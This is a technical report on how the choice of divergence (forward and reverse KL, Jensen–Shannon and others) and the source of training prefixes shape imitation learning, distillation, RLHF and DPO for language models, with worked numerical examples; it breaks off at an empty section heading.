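# Divergence choice in imitation learning and what it predicts about fine-tuned language models

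## Policies, prefixes and divergences

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Researchers use it where good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward. ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s, learned to steer by mimicking human drivers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) also classes the training of language models on example text as imitation learning.

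In either case, the system learns a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Training it requires a divergence, which measures how far the learner's policy is from the expert's. Two divergences can rank the same pair of imperfect learners in opposite orders. Whoever trains the learner must also decide whether to measure the difference in the states the expert visits or in those the learner reaches. This decision is separate from the choice of divergence, although papers often change both at once.

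### Text generation as a decision process

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, a model continues the words "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue". In the vocabulary of decision processes, the state is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix, which always has the same, known result. The process stops when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), that token leads to a final state with no further reward. The reward for the whole response arrives at that last step, and the reward at every earlier step is zero.

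Since nothing random happens between one token and the next, the probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The mix of prefixes therefore depends only on the prompts and on the policy that generated the earlier tokens, so a different policy produces a different mix.

A coarser description of the same process treats the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) sets out both versions, and *From r to Q* (2024) uses a separate notation for each. Robotics papers often use the state-action distribution, or occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) would ideally match whole trajectories, but the number of possible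 trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so they compare state-action distributions instead.

### Five divergences and one convention

Most of the divergences in this literature belong to one family, the f-divergences. Take a target distribution $P$ and a learner's distribution $Q$ over the same outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ for outcome $i$. Then

$$D_f(P,Q)=\sum_i q_i\,f(u_i),\qquad u_i=p_i/q_i$$

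where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The ratio $p/q$ equals 1 wherever the two distributions agree, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The choice of $f$ sets the price of each kind of disagreement.

Suppose that after "The color of the sky is", the target assigns probability 0.5 to "blue", 0.4 to "grey" and 0.1 to "black", while the learner assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The five divergences relevant here then have the following values, using natural logarithms and writing KL for Kullback–Leibler.

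| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Written out | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u$ | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ | 0.320 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\sum q\log(q/p)$ | 0.237 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | $\tfrac12\sum p\log(p/m)+\tfrac12\sum q\log(q/m)$, with $m=\tfrac{p+q}{2}$ | 0.066 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.300 |
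| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $\sum (p-q)^2/q$ | 1.013 |

The forward KL, for instance, is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.320. The five values are on different scales, so comparing 0.320 with 1.013 is not meaningful, but any one divergence can be used to rank several learners.

Some of these formulas differ slightly from those in the literature. In the much fuller table in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), the Jensen–Shannon $f$ lacks the factor of one half, which would give 0.131 here, and the chi-squared sum has $p$ in the denominator, which would give 0.405.

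The order of the arguments causes more trouble because papers differ on it. Ke and colleagues put the expert first, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, put the teacher first, so $u\log u$ gives forward KL in both. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), writing about preference tuning in *Beyond Reverse KL*, put the policy in training first and the reference model second. Their table therefore correctly lists $u\log u$ as reverse KL and $-\log u$ as forward KL. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses forward KL for the average log ratio under the target (expert, teacher or reference) and reverse KL for the average under the learner.

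The two directions differ most on outcomes that are in only one distribution's support, the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. If the learner never writes "grey" and moves that probability to "blue", the forward KL is infinite, because the target does write "grey", while the reverse KL is only 0.529. If the target never writes "black" but the learner sometimes does, the reverse KL is infinite. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice these divergences are large rather than infinite. For example, a learner that writes "grey" one time in a million has a forward KL of about 4.87.

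That is enough to reverse a ranking. Another learner, which writes "black" 80% of the time and the other two words 10% each, has a forward KL of 1.15 and a reverse KL of 1.36. It ranks ahead of the learner that almost never writes "grey" under forward KL, but behind it under reverse KL.

### Whose prefixes

All of this concerns one prefix. A response contains many, and the training objective has to average over them somehow. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the average in a form that keeps both decisions visible. Let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the distributions that the target policy $\pi_T$ and the learner $\pi_\theta$ give for token $t$ of a response $y$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With the target first, as above, the average divergence over the $|y|$ tokens of that response is

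$$\bar D(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D(P_t,Q_t)$$

The training loss is the mean of $\bar D(y)$ over all prompts and over the responses that some policy $\rho$ generates for them. Training is on-policy when $\rho$ is the learner and off-policy otherwise.

Two combinations of divergence and prefix source are common. The forward KL between whole-response distributions equals the sum of the per-token forward KLs, averaged over prefixes that the target wrote. The reverse KL between whole-response distributions equals the sum of the per-token reverse KLs, averaged over prefixes that the learner wrote. A trainer can also use forward KL on the learner's prefixes, or reverse KL on the target's, when the full next-token distributions of both models are available.

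### Four ways to train a policy

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible in the states the expert visited. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model does the same with the tokens of example responses. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the data, which equals the entropy of the target plus the forward KL from target to learner. In the sky example the loss is 1.263, of which 0.943 is the target's entropy and 0.320 is the forward KL. Changing the learner does not affect the target's entropy, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves for whole responses. The target here is whatever process produced the data, including its mistakes.

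Distillation trains a student model to resemble a teacher model, usually a larger one. The teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, not just a recorded token, so the student can learn that "grey" was nearly as good an answer as "blue". A form that needs less compute fine-tunes the student on responses the teacher has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each prefix the student reached. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the older, offline kind as forward-KL training and the standard on-policy kind as reverse-KL training. Comparing the two models' probabilities usually requires that both models split text into the same tokens.

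Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model $r$ learns to score responses accordingly. It typically assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model then writes responses, and training raises their scores while charging for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

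$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is an average over the tuned model's own responses, which makes it a reverse KL. Implementations estimate it by sampling a response and subtracting its log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the tuned model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too far towards a high reward can repeat itself, switch languages or produce nonsense. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses the effect of replacing the reverse KL with other f-divergences.

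Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on a fixed dataset of chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$. If $h_\theta(x,y)$ stands for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

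$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_c)-h_\theta(x,y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

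### A target to copy and a reference not to leave

These methods use the same divergence formulas for two different purposes. In behaviour cloning and distillation, the divergence measures the distance to a target that the learner should copy. It is the entire objective, so a divergence of zero is complete success. In RLHF, the divergence measures the distance from a reference that the learner should stay close to. It is a penalty weighed against reward, and it is zero when tuning has changed nothing. DPO uses the divergence for the same purpose as RLHF, though its loss contains no separate KL term. Ke and colleagues study the first use and Wang and colleagues study the second, with nearly the same table of functions.

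A learner with enough flexibility and data to match its target exactly reaches the same policy whichever of the five divergences it minimises. The choice matters only when the learner falls short of the target. Forward KL then tends to spread probability over everything the target does (mode-covering), while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on part of what the target does (mode-seeking). With a reference and a reward, by contrast, the best policy differs from the reference whenever some responses score higher than others. The choice of $f$ affects how far the policy moves and towards which responses, even for a perfectly flexible learner. In Wang and colleagues' general solution, the optimal policy is the reference probability multiplied by a function of the reward, and that function is the inverse of the derivative of $f$.

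The reference is also a weaker standard than an expert's demonstrations. Those demonstrations are supposed to show what the learner should do, whereas people tune a model on preferences because they want something better than the reference. A response that the reference rarely gives may therefore be bad, or it may be the improvement they want.

### Three meanings of off-distribution

"Off-distribution" means outside what training sampled, and the phrase covers three situations that call for different evidence.

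The prompts may be new to the model. Lambert describes a card game in which a model must combine four cards arithmetically to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so the task has changed before the model generates any text.

Even when the prompt is familiar, a model may write a prefix that its training data did not contain. In Song and Zheng's example, a student model makes an error halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's original solution contains no such error, so it does not show how to continue from there.

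Responses may also be missing from the data, even when their prompt is in it. Suppose a preference dataset holds two responses to a prompt, and the model initially gives each a probability of 0.2. DPO can reduce its loss by halving the chosen response's probability to 0.1 and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth, 0.025, as in the earlier example. The total probability of all other responses then rises from 0.6 to 0.875, though the dataset contains no comparisons of them. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in practice. How much this matters depends partly on coverage, meaning how well the data or the reference policy represents the responses that another policy would produce.

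Since 2010, imitation research has mostly studied the first job of a divergence, copying a target, with robots and later with distilled language models. Most of its warnings concern unfamiliar states. Preference tuning uses a divergence for the second job, keeping a model near a reference, and its users care about all three kinds of departure from the training data. Which findings about copying a target also predict how a preference-tuned model behaves?

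## What each divergence does when the learner cannot match its target

All five divergences are zero when the learner matches its target and positive otherwise, so the choice of divergence affects the final policy only if training ends short of the target. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) proves that every divergence with a strictly convex $f$ is zero only at the target. Total variation's $f$ consists of two straight lines, so it is not strictly convex, but total variation is also zero only at the target because it adds up absolute differences.

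### Near the target and far from it

Most of these divergences train a learner in nearly the same way even when it is only close to the target. The same paper shows that $D_f(P,Q)\approx f''(1)\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ for nearby distributions, where $f''(1)$ is the curvature of $f$ where the two probabilities are equal. $f''(1)$ is 1 for both directions of KL, 2 for chi-squared and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon.

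The approximation is very good in the sky example, where the target's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A learner at 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10 has a forward KL of 0.000226 and a reverse KL of 0.000225. Its chi-squared divergence is twice as large, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence is a quarter as large. These constant factors change the length of a training step but not its direction.

Total variation is the exception because its $f$ has a corner at 1. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) states the condition that $f$ must be twice differentiable at 1, with positive curvature there. When the learner's error is small, halving it halves the total variation but cuts the other four divergences to about a quarter.

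*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) derives the corresponding result for gradients. On a fixed set of prefixes, forward and reverse KL push a nearby learner in the same direction, whichever policy generated the prefixes. "Nearby" here means that the ratio of the learner's probability to the target's is close to 1 for every token, which a low average KL does not guarantee. If the target gives some token a probability of one in a million and the learner gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is off by a factor of 100, yet the token changes either KL by less than 0.0005.

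Language-model distillation rarely meets the condition. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum, but real students are often much smaller than their teachers, and vocabularies are large.

A capable learner can also fall short because it starts too far away. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) works out how each KL changes with the logit $z_b$ of a token $b$. In the notation used here, with $P$ for the target and $Q$ for the learner, the gradients are

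$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\partial z_b}=q_b-p_b,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\partial z_b}=q_b\left[\log\frac{q_b}{p_b}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right]$$

The second expression is multiplied by $q_b$, so it is close to zero for a token the learner almost never produces. The learner from the previous section writes "grey" one time in a million, while the target writes it 40% of the time. The gradient on that token's logit is −0.4 under forward KL and about −0.000013 under reverse KL, which is some 30,000 times smaller. The two objectives have the same minimum, but reverse KL does almost nothing to raise this learner's logit for "grey" directly.

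### Two good options and a crash

In the standard example of a learner that cannot represent its target, an expert driver steers left of a tree half the time and right of it the other half. Ke and colleagues consider a learner whose steering distribution is a single Gaussian of fixed width. It can learn to pass on the left, learn to pass on the right, or average the two and hit the tree.

They reduce the problem to a bandit, a task with one state and one decision. In a simplified form, the expert takes each of the first two actions half the time and never takes the third, which is a crash, so its policy is (½, ½, 0). The learner must adopt one of two policies. Policy A, (1, 0, 0), always takes the first action and never the second. Policy M, (e, e, 1 − 2e), takes each of the expert's two actions with probability e and otherwise crashes.

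| Policy | How often it crashes | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| M, e = 0.20 | 60% | 0.916 | infinite | 0.274 |
| M, e = 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| M, e = 0.28 | 44% | 0.580 | infinite | 0.184 |

Forward KL is infinite for A because A never takes the expert's second action. For M it is −log(2e), which is finite for any e above zero. Crashes affect this value only by taking probability away from the good actions. Reverse KL is log 2 for A and infinite for M at any crash rate above zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence is equal for the two policies at e = 0.25, lower for M above that value, and lower for A below it.

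The contrast remains without the zeros that cause the infinities. If every zero in the expert's policy and in A is replaced with one in a million, forward KL still ranks M first unless M crashes more than 99.8% of the time, while reverse KL ranks A first unless M crashes less than about 7% of the time. In Ke and colleagues' plot, reverse KL also switches to ranking M first at the end of the range where M crashes least.

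Their second test was a grid of nine cells with an undesirable cell in the centre, noisy movement, and an expert that reached the goal by two different routes. They enumerated the available policies and computed the divergences exactly. The policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon gave a policy that fell between them. Training by gradient steps, which relied on divergences estimated from samples, gave the same results. For the best-scoring policies, the estimates of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often far below the true values, which adds a second source of error.

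The larger experiments provide less evidence on this. Ke and colleagues trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared only reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Reverse KL reached a higher reward on three tasks (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and a similar one on the other three (Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d). But the experts were trained policies with a single way of doing each task, so the learner had no second habit to drop or average. Both learners also got stuck until the researchers mixed in some of the true reward, with a weight of 0.2, and pure imitation has no such reward. The results suggest that reverse KL can be easier to optimise, but the experiments did not test whether it handles an expert with several habits more safely.

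In the tree example, the learner crashes because it cannot put half its probability on each side. A language model's softmax can split probability evenly between two words after any one prefix. The model fails to match its target instead because one set of weights has to serve an enormous number of prefixes.

### Forward KL makes the learner less certain than its target

Zucchet and Linderman built a small model with this limitation. Each of 2,048 contexts has a random vector of 128 numbers, and a single weight matrix turns the vector into probabilities for 64 tokens. The matrix can match the teacher on a small number of contexts, but with more it has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others.

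They tracked the entropy of the student, $H(Q)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For forward KL they prove an exact relation. Once training has converged,

$$\bar H(\pi_\theta)=\bar H(\pi_T)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right]$$

where the bars and the expectation are averages over the training prefixes. The student is less certain than the teacher by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove.

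The proof's only assumption about the learner is that training can multiply all its logits by a common factor. This holds for any model with an ordinary softmax output layer.

1. At a converged solution, a tiny rescaling of the logits leaves the average loss unchanged.
2. The rate at which rescaling changes the loss is the average logit under the student minus the average logit under the teacher. Averaged over prefixes, the two must therefore be equal.
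3. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant for that prefix, so the student's average log-probability is also the same under both distributions.
4. Under the student, that average is minus the student's entropy. Under the teacher, it is minus the cross-entropy, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

Suppose the learner in the sky example cannot tell "grey" from "black" and always gives them equal probability. Its best policy under forward KL then has probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy of that policy is 1.0397, which is the target's entropy of 0.9433 plus the remaining forward KL of 0.0964. The learner writes "black" 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the target.

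Ordinary training on text also minimises forward KL, so the relation predicts that a converged model's average entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and on eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Entropy and loss matched closely on the data each model had last been trained on, even though developers usually stop training before convergence.

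After supervised fine-tuning, the match held on the fine-tuning data but broke on the pretraining data. The guarantee covers only the distribution the model was most recently trained on. Fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which raises entropy relative to the target, but it still lowered the models' entropy everywhere because fine-tuning data are much less varied than web text.

A small forward KL also does not mean that the student's output is good. Piskorz and colleagues trained students with forward KL on prefixes the students had written. Early in training, the divergence became small at some token positions while the teacher's entropy approached that of a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, so the student had matched predictions that were close to random.

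### Reverse KL usually concentrates

Forward KL is commonly called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. The usual illustration, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reproduces, fits a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks. The forward-KL fit spreads across both peaks, while the reverse-KL fit centers on one.

No exact relation like the one for forward KL exists for reverse KL. Writing it out shows why:

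$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i-H(Q)$$

The first term is smallest when the learner puts all its probability on the target's most probable token. The second favours spreading probability across tokens. The first term dominates when the target makes a few tokens much more probable than the rest. When the target is nearly flat, the first term is nearly the same for every token, so the second dominates.

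The learner that cannot tell "grey" from "black" is an example of this. Its best policy under reverse KL has probabilities 0.556, 0.222 and 0.222, with an entropy of 0.995. That is lower than the 1.040 it reaches under forward KL but higher than the target's 0.943, so reverse KL makes this learner less certain than its target.

The same thing happened in Zucchet and Linderman's small model, where reverse KL lowered the student's entropy in a wide range of settings but raised it above the teacher's when there were enough contexts or the teacher was diffuse enough. They prove that for a nearly uniform teacher, forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon family all reduce to the same least-squares problem, so they share a solution. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy, though they expect it to do so at some individual prefixes.

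Even in the Gaussian example, minimizing reverse KL does not always select a single peak. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fits one Gaussian to a mixture of two this way, and the result spreads over both peaks and the low-probability region between them. Reducing the weight on the entropy term makes the Gaussian fit a single peak again.

The "forward KL covers" half of the slogan is more reliable but incomplete. Forward KL does keep probability on everything the target does, but a learner that cannot do this precisely also puts probability on things the target rarely or never does, such as policy M's crashes or the extra "black" skies.

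Trainers often use a weighted divergence that falls between forward and reverse KL. In the small model, early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the weight moved towards reverse KL. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at a certain weight. The same weight can have a mild or a drastic effect depending on when training stops.

### Divergence against sampling

On-policy distillation is reputed to make a student's outputs less varied. Since it usually combines reverse KL with prefixes the student wrote, either could be the cause. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two factors, using a set-up from *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026). The student was a base model with 0.6 billion parameters from the open-weight Qwen3 family, and the teachers were three larger Qwen3 models. With each teacher, they ran all four combinations of two divergences and two prefix sources on mathematics problems.

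Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of prefixes. Training on the student's own prefixes gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, although it has a reputation for giving lower entropy. Changing the divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as changing the source of prefixes. Each of the twelve runs used a single random seed, so the ratio is rough, but the direction was the same throughout.

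Other studies found a difference in the same direction. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared the two divergences on science questions, using the same student, teacher and data, and training on student-written responses in both cases. Entropy was higher under forward KL at every checkpoint measured, although the two implementations also estimated their divergences differently. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 comparison on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which forward KL gave the most diverse output, reverse KL gave the least, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between.

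### When the student becomes its own teacher

These effects can compound in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives extra information, such as a correct solution. The extra information lowers the entropy of the teacher's predictions, and training the student to match them lowers the student's entropy too. If the teacher is then updated with the student's new weights, it starts the next round with lower entropy than before.

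Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Entropy stayed stable under their default setup, which used an even mixture of the two KL directions and a teacher whose weights were a slow moving average of the student's. Entropy collapsed when they switched to reverse KL, and also when they kept the default divergence but let the teacher copy the student's current weights at every step. The chemistry runs used one seed each, but a repeat on school mathematics with a smaller model and three seeds showed the same behaviour.

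Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *E²-OPSD*, report the opposite failure, which they call entropy overshoot. They used forward KL and a frozen teacher that could see the solution to each problem, and the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. They attribute this partly to the teacher, whose confidence does not carry over to prefixes the student wrote, and partly to forward KL, which keeps spreading probability after the student's distribution has become too diffuse.

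The entropy relation suggests that some overshoot is unavoidable. A student that cannot see the solution cannot fully match a teacher that can, so at its forward-KL optimum its entropy must exceed the teacher's by the remaining divergence. Liu and colleagues clip and truncate their loss, so the relation holds only approximately for them. As a remedy, they apply forward KL to tokens where the student is more certain than the teacher and reverse KL to tokens where it is less certain.

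### Using both directions

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, choose the divergence by the teacher's entropy alone. They first measured entropy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's entropy was at least 1.0 for 18.5% of tokens in responses from the teacher, Qwen3-8B, but for only 6.8% in responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled with reverse KL. At such high-entropy points, a solution could often continue in several valid ways.

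A toy test suggested a second problem, that training with reverse KL may be less stable when the teacher's distribution is flatter. The student learned from a fixed teacher distribution over 80 options, five of which stood out. Its top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was sharply peaked, and 84 times with a flatter version of the same teacher. Each update used a single option sampled from the student's own top ten, so some of this instability may come from the sampling rather than from reverse KL.

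Their hybrid uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which was 15–20% of tokens once training had settled. They compute forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, to save memory and to avoid training the student on the teacher's least likely tokens. They compared the hybrid with reverse KL alone on six mathematics benchmarks, giving each model eight attempts at every problem.

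| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 points | 1.37 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 points | 2.39 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 points | 5.05 points |

The larger gains in the last column would be expected if the hybrid mainly preserves alternative routes to a solution. The average gain of 5.05 needs some caution, because the benchmarks count equally and two of the small ones supply more than half of it. On AIME 2024 the hybrid solved three more problems out of 30, and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, three more out of 40.

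The comparisons with other methods are more informative about why the hybrid works. When Jin and colleagues applied the extra forward KL to a random 20% of tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did worse on most benchmarks, so the placement matters. They also tried reverse KL with a bonus for high entropy. This kept the student's overall entropy about as high as the hybrid did, but the student's scores were mostly lower. Where the teacher was uncertain, the student's forward KL from the teacher was also higher, which means the student was spreading probability over different tokens than the teacher was.

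## Adversarial imitation and the matching of states

A robot trained by behaviour cloning has no example to follow once it drifts from the states the expert visited. Adversarial imitation lets the learner act and rewards it both for reaching states the expert reaches and for acting as the expert does there. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes this as training a policy to "get back on the rails".

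### Turning a classifier into a reward

The original method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It repeats three steps.

1. The learner acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert.
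3. A reward computed from $D$ replaces the missing task reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of it.

Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over an episode, so an action earns credit for the states it leads to later. This lets the method teach a learner to recover from a mistake. The expert need not answer questions during training, but the learner needs a lot of trial and error, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes can be risky on a physical robot.

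### Why this minimises a divergence

Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the state-action distributions of the expert and the learner, and let $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. Nobody can compute $u$ directly, because both distributions depend on the physics of the environment. Nowozin and colleagues' *f-GAN* gets around this with the convex conjugate of $f$, which is $f^*(t)=\sup_u[ut-f(u)]$. For the convex functions used here, $f(u)=\sup_t[ut-f^*(t)]$ also holds. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

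$$D_f(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side contains only averages, which can be estimated from samples. A neural network represents $T$ and is trained to maximize the expression, while the policy is trained to minimize it. Only the second term depends on the policy, so the policy's reward is $f^*(T)$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, call this general scheme f-MAX.

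The best $T$ is $f'(u)$, as Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain, so the reward is a function of the ratio alone:

$$f^*(f'(u))=u f'(u)-f(u)$$

This equals $\log u-1$ for reverse KL, $\log(1+u)$ for Jensen–Shannon (up to a constant and a scale factor), and $u$ for forward KL.

An ordinary classifier can supply the ratio for all of these. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and learner pairs and maximises the average log-probability of the correct label. For each pair it maximises $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, and the discriminator's logit is then

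$$\ell(s,a)=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

If a pair is four times as common in the expert's behaviour as in the learner's, $D$ is 0.8 and $\ell$ is 1.39.

### What each reward encourages

Three well-known methods differ mainly in how they convert this logit into a reward. AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and FAIRL is Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward-KL version of it. The last three columns give the reward when the expert produces a pair four times as often as the learner, equally often, and a quarter as often.

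| Method | Divergence | Reward | Expert 4× | Equal | Expert ¼× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | $-\log(1-D)=\log(1+e^\ell)$ | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| AIRL | reverse KL | $\log D-\log(1-D)=\ell$ | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| FAIRL | forward KL | $-\ell e^\ell$ | −5.55 | 0 | 0.35 |

AIRL's reward is positive for behavior the expert shows more often than the learner, and negative for behavior the expert shows less often. GAIL's reward ranks behavior in the same order but is never negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead write GAIL's reward as $\log D$, which is never positive. The reward's sign affects what the learner does when episodes can end early.

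FAIRL's reward has a very different shape. It peaks at 0.37, where the expert produces a pair about 37% as often as the learner, and approaches zero where the learner produces the pair far more often than the expert. It falls steeply where the expert produces the pair more often than the learner. Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the logit to between −10 and 10, and at $\ell=10$ the reward is about −220,000. They interpret the shape as making the learner cover the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards.

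They arrived at this reward because they thought f-MAX could not handle forward KL. The f-MAX reward would be $u$, whose average under the learner is always 1, so they concluded that the policy could learn nothing from it. FAIRL instead uses $-f(u)$, whose average under the learner is minus the forward KL. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the same reward but calls the divergence reverse KL, another example of the naming problem.

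The sky example, which has only one state, shows a weakness in this argument. The target's probabilities for "blue", "grey" and "black" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the learner's are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. FAIRL's rewards are then 0.29, −5.55 and 0, and their average under the learner is −0.320, as it should be. But a policy update that treats those rewards as fixed makes "grey" even rarer, when the learner already writes it too rarely. The rejected reward $u$ gives 0.625, 4 and 1, which pushes the learner towards "grey". The average of $u$ stays at 1 only if the discriminator changes along with the policy, but the discriminator is fixed during a policy update.

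Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, derived the exact gradient of the divergence between state distributions, and it agrees with the sky example. For forward KL, the gradient raises rewards where $u$ is high. FAIRL can still train good policies, as the next experiment shows, but its success or failure is not reliable evidence of what forward KL does.

The name AIRL covers two algorithms. In the original, the discriminator's logit contains the term $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which changes during the policy update. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a plain discriminator, and Ni and colleagues argue that only the plain version minimises reverse KL between state-action distributions. Arenz and Neumann, however, show that the original optimises an upper bound on that reverse KL. With an optimal discriminator, any policy that improves the bound therefore also reduces the divergence, even after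 a large update. In the plain version, the reward is reliable only for small updates.

### State matching or the direction of KL

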